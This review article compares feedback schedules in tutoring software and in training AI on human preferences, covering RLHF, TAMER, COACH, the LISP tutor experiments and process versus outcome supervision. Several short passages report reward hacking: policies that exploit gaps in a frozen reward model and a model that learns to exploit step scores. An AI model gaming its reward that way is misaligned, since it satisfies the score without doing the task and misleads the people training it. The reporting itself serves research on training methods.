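# How often and when learning agents need human feedback: evidence from tutoring research and from training on human preferences

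## What feedback is in tutoring and in training on human preferences

Feedback is information that a person or machine gives a learner about its performance on a task. A teacher gives a student feedback by marking a line of algebra as wrong. A contractor gives feedback by picking the better of two chatbot answers, and AI companies train their models partly on large collections of such choices, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect human judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people will judge favourably.

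A model in training produces far more behaviour than people can judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks, which can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience to learn a task. Paying someone to score all of that experience would have been too expensive, so people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Someone therefore has to choose what people will judge, and when. The rule for this choice is a feedback schedule, which fixes how many judgements people give and at what points in learning.

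Since the late 1960s, researchers who build tutoring software have also studied how often and when learners need feedback. A program can check every step a student takes at almost no cost, so these researchers mostly ask what helps the student learn and only rarely what they can afford.

### The tutoring loop

*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes tutoring software as two nested loops. The outer loop picks a task, such as the next algebra problem. The inner loop runs once for each step, an on-screen action that moves the task forward, such as typing a line of working. In its simplest form, the system may offer a hint, the student attempts a step, and the system gives feedback on it. This repeats until the student submits a solution. Designers still use this structure. For example, *SCRIPT* (2026), a programming tutor for German university students, has an outer loop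 for tasks and an inner loop that generates hints about the next step.

The inner loop relies on two functions. A step analyser classifies what the student typed as correct or incorrect and sometimes names the error. A step generator produces a step the student could take next, which the tutor can use to make a hint. Suppose a student has reached 2.3x = 42.45 and types x = 18.45. The exact quotient is 18.4565…, so the rounded answer should be 18.46. If the designers programmed the analyser to recognise rounding errors, the tutor can point out the rounding. Otherwise, it can say only that the line is wrong and suggest another look. Tutors differ a good deal in whether they respond right away or stay silent for now.

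| Tutor | What it teaches | When the student learns whether a step is right | Further help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andes | College physics | At once: the step turns green or red | A hint, only when the student clicks for one |
| Algebra Cognitive Tutor | High-school algebra | At once | A hint on request, or after two wrong steps in a row |
| SQL-Tutor | Database queries | When the student clicks Submit | More detail with each new submission |
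| Sherlock | Repairing aircraft electronics | After the whole problem, unless a step is dangerous | The student's steps beside an expert's |

Human tutors do much the same things with less consistency. VanLehn's later review, *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, gathered the research for a forum on how people might teach robots and software agents. In one study it cites, tutors followed up 95% of the errors that students had not immediately caught themselves. In another, tutors acknowledged an error outright only 24% of the time, and otherwise preferred pauses, prompts and questions. VanLehn concludes that people are good at spotting mistakes but poor at working out why a learner made them. Human judges in RLHF do roughly the first of these tasks.

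### The RLHF loop

A tutoring system usually has some standard of correctness that its designers and the course instructors agreed on. RLHF exists for tasks where nobody can write such a standard down. Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They could not easily have programmed a score for a good backflip, but a person knows one on sight, and 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to train it. Their system ran three processes side by side:

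1. The policy, meaning the model in training seen as a rule for choosing actions, acts in its environment. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the score that the current reward model gives.
2. The system picks pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to an overseer, the person who judges. The overseer marks one clip as better, calls a tie, or declines to compare them, in which case the system drops the pair.
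3. A supervised learning algorithm fits the reward model to all the labels so far, a label being one recorded judgement.

For language models, the loop usually runs in stages. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to help train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained a starting policy on about 13,000 prompts with such examples. The contractors then ranked the models' outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the team trained the policy on 31,000 more prompts without human labels, using only the reward model's scores.

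In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which he keeps up to date, Lambert (2025) still teaches the method in three such steps. He also notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to mathematics or coding problems, much as a step analyser does.

### From a label to a reward

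A label says only that one output beat another, while the policy needs a number to maximise. The bridge between them is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives output A the reward $r_A$ and output B the reward $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

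With rewards of 1 and 0 this comes to 2.718 / 3.718, or about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 101 and 100 also give 0.73. A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another. Chess ratings work on the same principle. When the outputs are video clips, a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards at each moment in it, and a label compares the two totals but doesn't show which moment decided the preference.

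Fitting the reward model means adjusting it so that it assigns high probability to the labels people gave. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. For the pair with rewards 1 and 0, the penalty is 0.31 if the overseer picks A, as predicted, and 1.31 if the overseer picks B. The gradient on the gap between the two rewards is nearly three times as large for the surprising choice (0.73 against 0.27). A label that confirms a confident prediction changes the model very little, so the benefit of labelling depends on which pairs people label as well as how many.

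People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that an overseer answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better option is. This caps any predicted probability at 0.95. Without an allowance like this, one careless answer on an easy pair would incur a huge penalty and shift the learned rewards towards that answer.

### Two learners, and two meanings of "how often"

In RLHF, the reward model learns from people, and the policy learns from the reward model. The two models get feedback at different frequencies.

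One of Christiano and colleagues' experiments shows the difference. They trained an agent to keep level with other cars in the Atari driving game Enduro, using roughly 1,300 human comparisons over 4 million frames of play. The reward model therefore received about one comparison for every 3,000 frames, while the policy trained on predicted rewards throughout. If the team had collected half as many comparisons, the policy would have received the same amount of feedback, but that feedback would have been less accurate.

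This makes it risky to apply findings about how often students need feedback directly to RLHF. A tutor who gives feedback half as often leaves the student to work unaided between comments, and the benefits some educators claim for sparse feedback come from that unaided work. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model keeps scoring the policy's outputs however few labels people supply, so the policy never works unaided. The nearest equivalent to a tutor's sparse feedback would be to withhold the reward model's scores, which is different from collecting fewer labels.

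Tutoring systems also contain a learned model, but it estimates the learner, while the reward model in RLHF estimates the judge. *TutorGym* (2025), a testbed for AI tutors and simulated students, lists the usual parts of a tutoring system as an interface, a tutor model that follows the student's steps, and a student model that estimates which skills the student has mastered. A tutor can use the student model to decide when help is no longer necessary, but basic RLHF has no equivalent model.

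In some older methods, surveyed in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), a trainer watches an agent and scores its actions as they happen. TAMER treats the scores as a fixed standard and fits a predictor to them. COACH is based on the assumption that trainers judge an action against the agent's current habits. A trainer may praise a clumsy success early on and ignore the same act a week later, when the agent usually does better. If COACH's assumption is right, a score is fully meaningful only for the version of the agent that earned it, and old scores become less useful as the agent changes. Comparisons between two outputs suffer less from this problem, because the overseer sees both and need not remember how good the agent used to be.

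### Four choices that people often run together

A feedback schedule involves at least four decisions, and "more feedback" or "earlier feedback" can refer to several of them.

The plainest is how many labels to collect. In Christiano and colleagues' simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward. In Atari games, 5,500 human labels gave mixed results. Part of any budget goes on cancelling out mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues give a formula that shows how fast this works. Suppose a trainer marks actions right or wrong and is correct with probability C each time, and that "right" marks for an action outnumber "wrong" marks by Δ. The probability that the action really is right is then

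$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With a trainer who is correct 80% of the time, a lead of one mark gives a probability of 0.80, a lead of two gives 0.94 and a lead of three gives 0.98. The third mark raises the probability much less than the second. The formula assumes that errors are independent, an assumption that fails if a trainer misunderstands the task.

Designers also decide how long after the act to give feedback. Andes gives it immediately, while Sherlock mostly waits until the student has found the fault. In RLHF, this delay has two parts. The first is between the output and the human judgement, during which the overseer may learn how things turned out. The second is between the judgement and the resulting change to the policy, and labels may sit in a dataset for weeks during this time. Unlike a student, whose memory of a step fades over such a gap, a training system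 keeps an exact record of the output.

The rate of feedback can also change over the course of learning. VanLehn mentions tutors who give weaker students immediate feedback and delay it for students close to mastery, which is one form of fading, the gradual withdrawal of help. In RLHF, developers similarly decide how to spread the labels over training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, where developers have only a dataset collected beforehand, from online RLHF, where they can gather more labels as they go. Between these two, developers can collect labels in a few large rounds. Ouyang and colleagues could have repeated their labelling and training stages indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from early policies trained only on written examples. Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training but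 at a decreasing rate, which they called label annealing.

Finally, systems differ in who or what decides when feedback is given. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis, separates just-in-time hints, which the system gives when it detects a struggling student, from on-demand hints, which the student requests. Students differ in how they use the chance to ask. VanLehn's review of human tutoring includes a study of medical students who asked about 3.3 substantial questions an hour, though they could ask whatever they liked. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) describes both students who avoid help they need and students who click rapidly through hints without thinking, which is a form of "gaming the system". In TAMER and COACH, the human trainer chooses when to give feedback. In Christiano and colleagues' system, an algorithm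 sent out the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, so the choice depended on the reward models' uncertainty rather than the policy's.

These decisions are easy to confuse because real systems differ in several of them at once. An experiment comparing Andes with Sherlock would vary the delay of feedback, its amount and who asks for it, so researchers could not attribute a difference in learning to any one of them. Christiano and colleagues isolated timing by keeping the number of labels constant but gathering them all at the start of training. Some policies then learned to exploit gaps in the reward model, which no longer changed.

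### The FELT framework and the untested question of timing

The most direct attempt to bring the two fields together is *Let Me Teach You*, an opinion paper by Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023). They criticized researchers who train language models on written feedback for relying on intuition about what makes feedback useful. Turning instead to education research, they started from a review of 15 models of feedback and built a framework called FELT, for feedback, errors, learner and task.

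Each part corresponds to something teachers already consider. The task has a difficulty, instructions and a type of answer, closed or open. The learner is the language model. Its prior knowledge comes from its size and pretraining, and it processes feedback through whichever training method the developers use. Errors differ in type and severity, so a wrong guess calls for a different response from a systematic mistake. Feedback has content, a source and a timing.

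Borges and colleagues focused mainly on the content of feedback, which they sorted into information about how the learner is doing, the goal, the procedure to follow next, and background that belongs to none of these. They also listed ten ways this content can vary in form, such as how detailed it is and whether it praises or criticises. A preference label provides very little of this information, less even than a short comment such as "Check your rounding". It shows that one output was preferred to another, but not whether either was good or how to improve it.

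Borges and colleagues found that educators disagree about when to give feedback. Early work favoured delay. Later authors thought that the best timing depends on the task and the learner, with delay suiting complex tasks and students who can find their own mistakes. Borges and colleagues therefore suggested that developers could ask a model to answer, then ask it to look for errors in its answer, and only then give feedback. One correction would then teach the model both whether its answer was right and whether its review was sound. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this. They also listed the effect of timing among the parts of FELT that still needed testing on language models.

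Later researchers have taken up the content of feedback more readily than its timing. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) narrowed the ten dimensions to five kinds of feedback for a study with human learners. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, trained small language models on rewards that mimicked four kinds of parental response, and found that the kind they call structural alignment improved grammar most. Neither study varied when the feedback arrived.

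The proposal to score a model's review of its own work has had better results. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced RISE, a method in which a model solves a mathematics problem and then grades its own solution. A program that has the right answer scores both the solution and the grade. The smallest model they trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged its own solutions correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% for the same model trained on problem-solving alone. Its problem-solving also improved, but by less. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) likewise makes judging solutions a training task in itself. Getting extra lessons from one correct answer therefore seems to work, at least where a program can do the marking. The part of the idea about delay remains untested, because RISE uses the scores for solutions and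 grades in the same update, and Liu and colleagues never compared an early score with a late one.

In *RLHS*, the study that comes closest to testing delayed feedback, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to help a customer choose a product whose features only the chatbot could see. A large language model standing in for the customer rated the conversations. For one version of the chatbot, it gave its rating as soon as the conversation ended. For the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer wanted. The team then tested both versions with 200 people and measured benefit on a scale where buying something unsuitable scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable item scored 1.

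The chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, worse than buying nothing, and the one trained on later ratings averaged 0.43. The team measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the item, and the regret rate was 0.64 for the first chatbot and 0.23 for the second. Yet people who rated the chatbots before learning how their purchase had turned out gave them almost the same score, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5.

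That result is good evidence for letting judges see consequences, but weak evidence about delay, because the later judge also knew more. Liang and colleagues attribute the benefit to this extra knowledge, since a judge who has to predict the outcome can be misled by the chatbot's optimistic claims. The delay also fell entirely between the conversation and the judgement. Both chatbots in the human trial learned from stored preferences through direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model, so the timing of feedback to the learner did not differ. A clean test of delay would make the judge wait just as long without learning anything new, and nobody appears to have run one on a language model.

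## The case for immediate and frequent feedback

Some tutors and trainers respond to every step as soon as the learner takes it. This keeps the learner from building on an error, so little practice is wasted, and it shows the learner which step was wrong. When feedback comes only at the end of a long problem, the learner has to work out which of the earlier steps was to blame. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

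### Model tracing

A group at Carnegie Mellon University built this view into its cognitive tutors, programs for teaching programming, geometry and algebra. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) reviews ten years of this work. The group started from a theory that a skill consists of many small if-then rules, called production rules. One rule in geometry is roughly: if the goal is to prove two triangles congruent, set a subgoal of proving that their corresponding parts are congruent. According to the theory, students can learn a theorem by reading it, but they acquire the rules for using it only by solving problems.

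Each tutor contains production rules that can solve its own exercises in the ways a student might. Model tracing means matching the student's actions to these rules as they happen. The group's first tutor for LISP, a programming language, did it roughly like this:

1. The tutor runs its rules from the student's current position to find the next actions that lie on a correct solution.
2. If the student takes one of these actions, the tutor makes no comment.
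3. If the action matches a "buggy" rule, which the designers wrote to reproduce a common mistake, the tutor explains the mistake and asks for another try.
4. If the student repeats one type of error three times, or makes two errors that the tutor can't recognise, the tutor supplies a correct next step.

In one exercise, the student has to write a function that counts down to list the whole numbers from 1 up to a given number. Suppose the student sets the counter to start at 1, which would be right for counting up. The tutor responds to that symbol before the student writes any of the loop that depends on it. When a correct action is ambiguous, for instance because a new variable could be either the counter or the list, the tutor shows a menu and the student chooses the intended meaning.

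Immediate correction also made the software feasible. A student who has been off track for ten steps could be following any of a huge number of plans, and a program can't sort through them all in real time. The designers kept that number small by requiring every action to lie on a path the tutor could interpret.

The psychological argument for immediate feedback held up less well. In Anderson's 1983 theory, learners form new rules from a memory of the steps they took, so a late correction forces them to piece together a longer stretch of work. In his later version, learners form rules by studying the finished solution, so it doesn't matter when they corrected each part. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that they had lost their main theoretical reason for immediate feedback. They kept the practical arguments that students spend less time stuck in errors and that the tutor can interpret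 their work more easily.

### The LISP tutor experiment

Corbett and Anderson tested the principle by varying how much control students had over feedback. Four groups, each using a different version of the tutor, attempted the same exercises over five lessons. The lessons began with a basic introduction and ended with recursion, the hardest topic.

| Version | Response to an error | Mean test score |
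|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | The tutor explains it at once and requires a correction | 55% |
| Error flagging | The tutor puts it in bold type at once, and the student decides when to fix it | 55% |
| Feedback on demand | The tutor stays silent until the student asks for a check | 58% |
| No feedback | The student can ask only whether the program is correct | 43% |

The immediate-feedback group finished the exercises fastest, followed by the error-flagging group and then the on-demand group. The group without feedback was slowest, taking about three times as long as the immediate-feedback group. The three tutored groups did not differ significantly on the tests, but all three did better than the group without feedback.

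Immediate feedback made students faster, but they learned no more from the same exercises than students who controlled their own feedback. The fourth group's low scores may also have little to do with timing. Those students gave up on about 25% of the exercises, while everyone else had to reach a working solution. Anderson and colleagues concluded that test performance depended mainly on which exercises students had solved and understood. In a later handbook chapter, *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson (1997) placed a new principle above their existing eight, that the tutor should enable students to complete each problem successfully.

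Speed still matters because a class has a fixed number of hours, and students who finish in a third of the time can move on to more exercises. Anderson and colleagues therefore argued that researchers should hold the required level of mastery constant and compare how long students take to reach it.

The on-demand group mostly received delayed feedback, because in 90% of exercises they did not ask for any until they had a complete draft. They scored as well as the immediate-feedback group, which fits with meta-analyses that find little consistent effect of timing on the skill being taught. The error-flagging group fixed 80% of flagged errors straight away, so they worked much like the immediate-feedback group, which had no choice.

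Immediate feedback may also save little time on easy material. Corbett and Anderson (1990), in *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, tried four similar versions on 55 students, but only for the first two lessons, where most students could solve the exercises without help. The groups did not differ significantly in time or test scores. Students with immediate feedback typed more correct symbols but worked more slowly. When a rule first came up in the second lesson, they got it right 83% of the time, compared with around 60% in the other groups, but took 18.9 seconds, compared with 11.5 to 15.7. Corbett and Anderson suspected that these students were cautious because the tutor reacted so strongly to each mistake. *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring* (Corbett and Anderson, 2001) reports on the same four kinds of feedback in a later programming tutor. The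 immediate-feedback group again finished fastest, and the three tutored groups again did equally well on tests.

How much the tutor explains seems to matter in a similar way. In another LISP study, some students received explanations of their errors, while others learned only that they had made one. Those with explanations fixed an error at the first attempt 65% of the time, against 38% for the rest. Yet the two groups scored 90% and 91% on a quiz straight afterwards, and 76% and 80% on the final exam. A geometry study by Jean McKendree did find a lasting benefit from explanations that she had tailored closely to each problem. Her students worked through a fixed number of problems, so without good explanations some of them finished before they had corrected their misunderstandings. The LISP students without explanations had enough practice to catch up.

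The later cognitive tutors still respond to each action immediately, but when an action is wrong, by default they only flag the error and let the student work out why. Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson accepted that a tutor who catches every error can deprive students of practice in catching their own, which is the main objection from those who favour delayed feedback.

### TAMER: spreading a signal over recent actions

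Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, made a similar case for training software agents. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent may receive a reward only at the end of a task and then has to work out which of its actions earned it. A person watching the agent can foresee where an action will lead and judge it within a second or so. In their method, TAMER, the trainer presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad, and the agent takes the action its model predicts the trainer will rate highest. It doesn't plan ahead, because the trainer has already taken the consequences into account.

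The difficulty is that people take time to react. In Tetris, where the agent places less than one piece per second, the trainer can respond to each placement. In Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out, and the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. By the time the trainer has pressed a key, the agent has moved on. TAMER therefore divides the credit for each signal among several recent actions, according to how likely it is that the trainer was responding to each one. If $f$ is the probability density of the trainer's reaction time, an action that began $t_i$ seconds before the signal and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it receives the credit

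$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every reaction time between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Suppose the trainer presses the "good" key, worth +1. The latest action began 0.15 seconds ago, too recently for the trainer to have reacted to it, so it receives no credit. The action before it lasted from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago. It overlaps the 0.4-second window by 0.10 seconds, so its credit is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. The two actions before that lie entirely inside the window and receive 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 each.

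| When the action took place | Credit | Predicted signal before | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0 seconds ago | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago | 0.25 | 0.2 | +0.02 |
| 0.45 to 0.30 seconds ago | 0.375 | 0.4 | +0.03 |
| 0.60 to 0.45 seconds ago | 0.375 | 0 | +0.03 |

The predictions in the third column are invented for this example. Their sum, weighted by credit, is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.20. The trainer gave 1, so the model's prediction was 0.80 too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, each prediction rises by 0.1 × 0.80 × its credit. This assumes each action has its own entry in the model. Knox and Stone used overlapping features, so a signal also changed the predictions for similar situations. If the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may not be paying attention.

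TAMER agents learned fast, but other methods eventually performed much better. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many candidate players, showed no progress in its first 500 games but cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people did better at first than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm tuned to do well over 20 attempts, but the algorithm caught up after about five. The trainers' own ability doesn't limit how well an agent can perform, though. Zhang and colleagues report that an agent trained with a later version of TAMER, which used deep neural networks, outperformed its trainers.

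### COACH: feedback as a comment on current behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested TAMER's assumption that trainers judge by a fixed standard. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. For the first two walks, the researchers had programmed each dog to go straight through the green, take an unnecessarily long detour around it, or take the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the long detour.

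The participants rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). For the first step of that third walk, ratings averaged +9.8 among people whose dog had previously crossed the green, −18.3 among those who had seen the detour, and −10.8 among those who had seen the best route. The dogs had all taken the same step, so the participants must have been judging it against what their dog had done before.

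Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that behaves like this, called the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then behaves as usual, and $V(s)$ is the total reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. For example, a dog might have three routes worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle route has an advantage of about +5 while the dog nearly always takes the worst route, because $V$ is close to 0, but about −5 once the dog nearly always takes the best, because $V$ is then close to 10. The advantage of the best route falls from 10 towards 0 as the dog takes it more often, which may be one reason trainers give less feedback over time.

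COACH uses the trainer's feedback in place of a standard algorithm's own estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's current behavior. Praise makes the agent more likely to repeat what it just did, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. This strengthens the case for prompt feedback. For example, a trainer might praise a dog for taking a mediocre route when it used to take a worse one, but if that praise arrives after the dog has learned a better route, it could teach the dog to get worse.

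MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, they matched each signal to the robot's action six decisions earlier, about 0.2 seconds before. Earlier actions also received some credit, which shrank the further back they were. For ordinary signals of +1 or −1, the credit halved about every half second. For a special reward of +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of behaviour at once.

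With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simplest and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer gave TAMER many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then later gave it just one for doing the same. The single reward was smaller than the total TAMER had predicted, so the model lowered its prediction and the robot drove off. In COACH, any reward for an action makes the robot more likely to repeat it.

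These trials demonstrate COACH but don't compare it fairly with TAMER, because the only trainer was a co-author who chose training strategies that COACH can use and TAMER can't. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH could learn poorly from three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was designed for. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

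### Judging each step or only the answer

Language models often solve a problem by writing out a chain of reasoning. An evaluator can judge only the final answer, which is called outcome supervision, or judge each step, which is called process supervision. The LISP tutor experiment included both kinds of feedback for human students, since the no-feedback group could find out only whether a finished program was correct. But a language model has usually written its whole solution before the evaluator marks any of it, so step labels identify a wrong step too late to stop the model from building on it.

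Early results favoured process supervision, though not for every purpose. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school mathematics problems. Outcome supervision produced a similar rate of wrong final answers with fewer labels, but to get the reasoning right too, the models needed step labels or a reward model that imitated them.

A year later, Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the methods on harder, competition-style problems. Collecting new human step labels for every experiment was too expensive, so they used a large reward model trained on such labels instead. It labelled solutions, either step by step or as a whole, to train smaller reward models. Other reward models learned only from whether the final answer was right. Each of these models then chose the best of 500 solutions to a problem. For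 every amount of training data tested, the models trained on step labels picked a correct solution most often.

Final-answer checks did worst, partly because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. But this test used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy, which would have had many chances to exploit the reward models' mistakes.

By 2025, developers had good evidence that outcome supervision alone could produce large gains. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with rewards only for correct final answers and for following a set format. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. They also tried process reward models, which score individual steps, but listed them as an unsuccessful attempt. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and the model being trained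 learned to exploit the step scores. Guo and colleagues still found process reward models useful for choosing among finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

Part of the trouble may come from how developers combine the step scores. If they add them, a policy can raise its total by producing many high-scoring steps, even when the argument as a whole fails. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step argument in which each step has a 99% chance of being right. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all are correct is only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. *Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that training on summed step scores could collapse almost at once. Scoring a solution by its worst step instead matched training on checked final answers in about 30% as many training steps.

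Another disadvantage of process supervision is that it requires more labelling. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that reaches a verdict on regulatory compliance through 12 steps of legal reasoning. Process supervision takes 12 judgements per case and outcome supervision takes one, so developers could label 12 times as many cases by outcome for a fixed number of human judgements. If people supply the labels, a comparison that gives both methods the same number of cases favours process supervision because it uses more judgements.

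### Are step labels statistically necessary?

Theorists have asked whether final outcomes contain enough information to make step labels unnecessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that they do under certain conditions. The idea is to look for a reward for each step such that the rewards in every solution add up to its known total. One total can't reveal which step was at fault, but many solutions that share some steps and differ in others can. For a policy whose solutions have $H$ steps, the gap between its true expected reward and the reward predicted for it is, up to a constant, at most

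$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of solutions with known totals, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With everything else fixed, doubling the length of a solution requires eight times as much data for the same guarantee, which is a substantial increase but far slower than exponential growth.

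The guarantee's usefulness depends mostly on $C$, which measures how well the data cover what the policy does. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some step and how often that step appears in the data. Earlier analyses used the ratio for whole solutions, which can be much larger. Suppose that at each of ten steps, the policy picks a certain action twice as often as it appears in the data, whatever came before. The ratio for each step is 2, but for a solution made entirely of such actions it is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Jia and colleagues showed that the smaller ratio is enough. They extended the result to preferences between whole solutions, the kind of label most RLHF uses, and concluded that any gap between the two kinds of supervision in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

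Jia and colleagues also examined a popular way of scoring steps without human labels, in which a model continues from each step and the score is how often it reaches the right answer. This score can mislead, because a step that lowers the chance of success from 95% to 90% still scores highly. They proved that the advantage, which is the change in the chance of success (here −5 percentage points), is a sound step reward. COACH treats human praise and blame as expressing this same quantity.

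Emadi reaches a more pessimistic conclusion for long chains. In his model, each later step blurs the difference between a good early step and a bad one, because both can lead to similar situations. If a fraction $\eta$ of the signal survives each step, the evidence about an early step shrinks exponentially with its distance from the outcome. Beyond a "critical horizon", learning from outcomes alone takes exponentially many examples. His figures for a factory correspond to the formula

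$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

where $n$ is the number of finished products tested and $\Delta^2$ is the strength of the original signal. With 10,000 test wafers, a signal of 0.2 and 85% survival per stage, final tests can reveal faults up to about 47 stages back. Ten times as many wafers would add only about 14 stages. Having a language model attempt each problem many times doesn't help much either, because the attempts resemble one another. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, any number of attempts is worth at most five independent ones.

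The two results are compatible because Jia and colleagues assume that the data cover the policy's behaviour well, whereas in Emadi's setting coverage gets exponentially worse as chains grow longer. The need for step labels therefore depends on how quickly coverage worsens in real reasoning, which neither proof establishes. DeepSeek-R1 shows that a model can improve greatly without step labels. This is consistent with Emadi's result, because his limit applies to working out whether a particular early step was good. A policy can still improve by making entire successful solutions more likely, including any bad steps they contain.

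Even where outcomes are not enough, Emadi's analysis requires a judgement on only some of the steps. The signal weakens with each step until a check restores it, so the hardest step to judge is the one furthest from the next check. Even spacing works best if every step weakens the signal equally. Otherwise, it is better to put more checks where the signal fades fastest. The number of checks still has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the chain.

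## The case for delayed and less frequent feedback

Most learners eventually have to work without a tutor to point out their errors. People who favour delayed or less frequent feedback want practice to prepare learners for this. They accept that constant correction improves performance while it lasts, but worry that learners come to depend on it and never learn to notice their own mistakes. For example, students using the immediate-feedback version of the LISP tutor never saw what a faulty program would do.

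### The guidance hypothesis

Much of this argument comes from research on movement, where psychologists call information about how a movement turned out "knowledge of results". Suppose a blindfolded woman is learning to push a lever through 60 degrees, and after each attempt an experimenter tells her how far off she was. If she hears "4 degrees short", she can push a little further next time. She can do this without paying attention to how the movement felt, since the number is more accurate than her own impression. But then she has no basis for correcting her movements when the experimenter stops giving numbers.

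In a 1984 review, Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter pointed out that most experiments on knowledge of results had measured people while they were still receiving it, so the experiments couldn't separate lasting improvement from the temporary help of the latest correction. The guidance hypothesis grew out of this review. *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, by Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, summarises it as saying that feedback helps when learners use it to reduce their errors and does harm when they rely on it. The hypothesis predicts that very frequent feedback will impair learning, and that feedback that guides the learner heavily may do so too. Winstein and her colleagues tested both predictions by combining two forms of feedback with two frequencies, and reported support for the hypothesis.

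The best-known test is an experiment that Carolee Winstein and Schmidt published in 1990. Some people received feedback on every attempt, others on only some attempts. According to the textbook *Motor learning fundamentals*, the two measures pointed in opposite directions:

- During practice, the people with constant feedback improved faster.
- Two days later, in a test without feedback, the people who had received less of it performed better.

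A trainer who saw only the practice scores would have chosen the wrong schedule.

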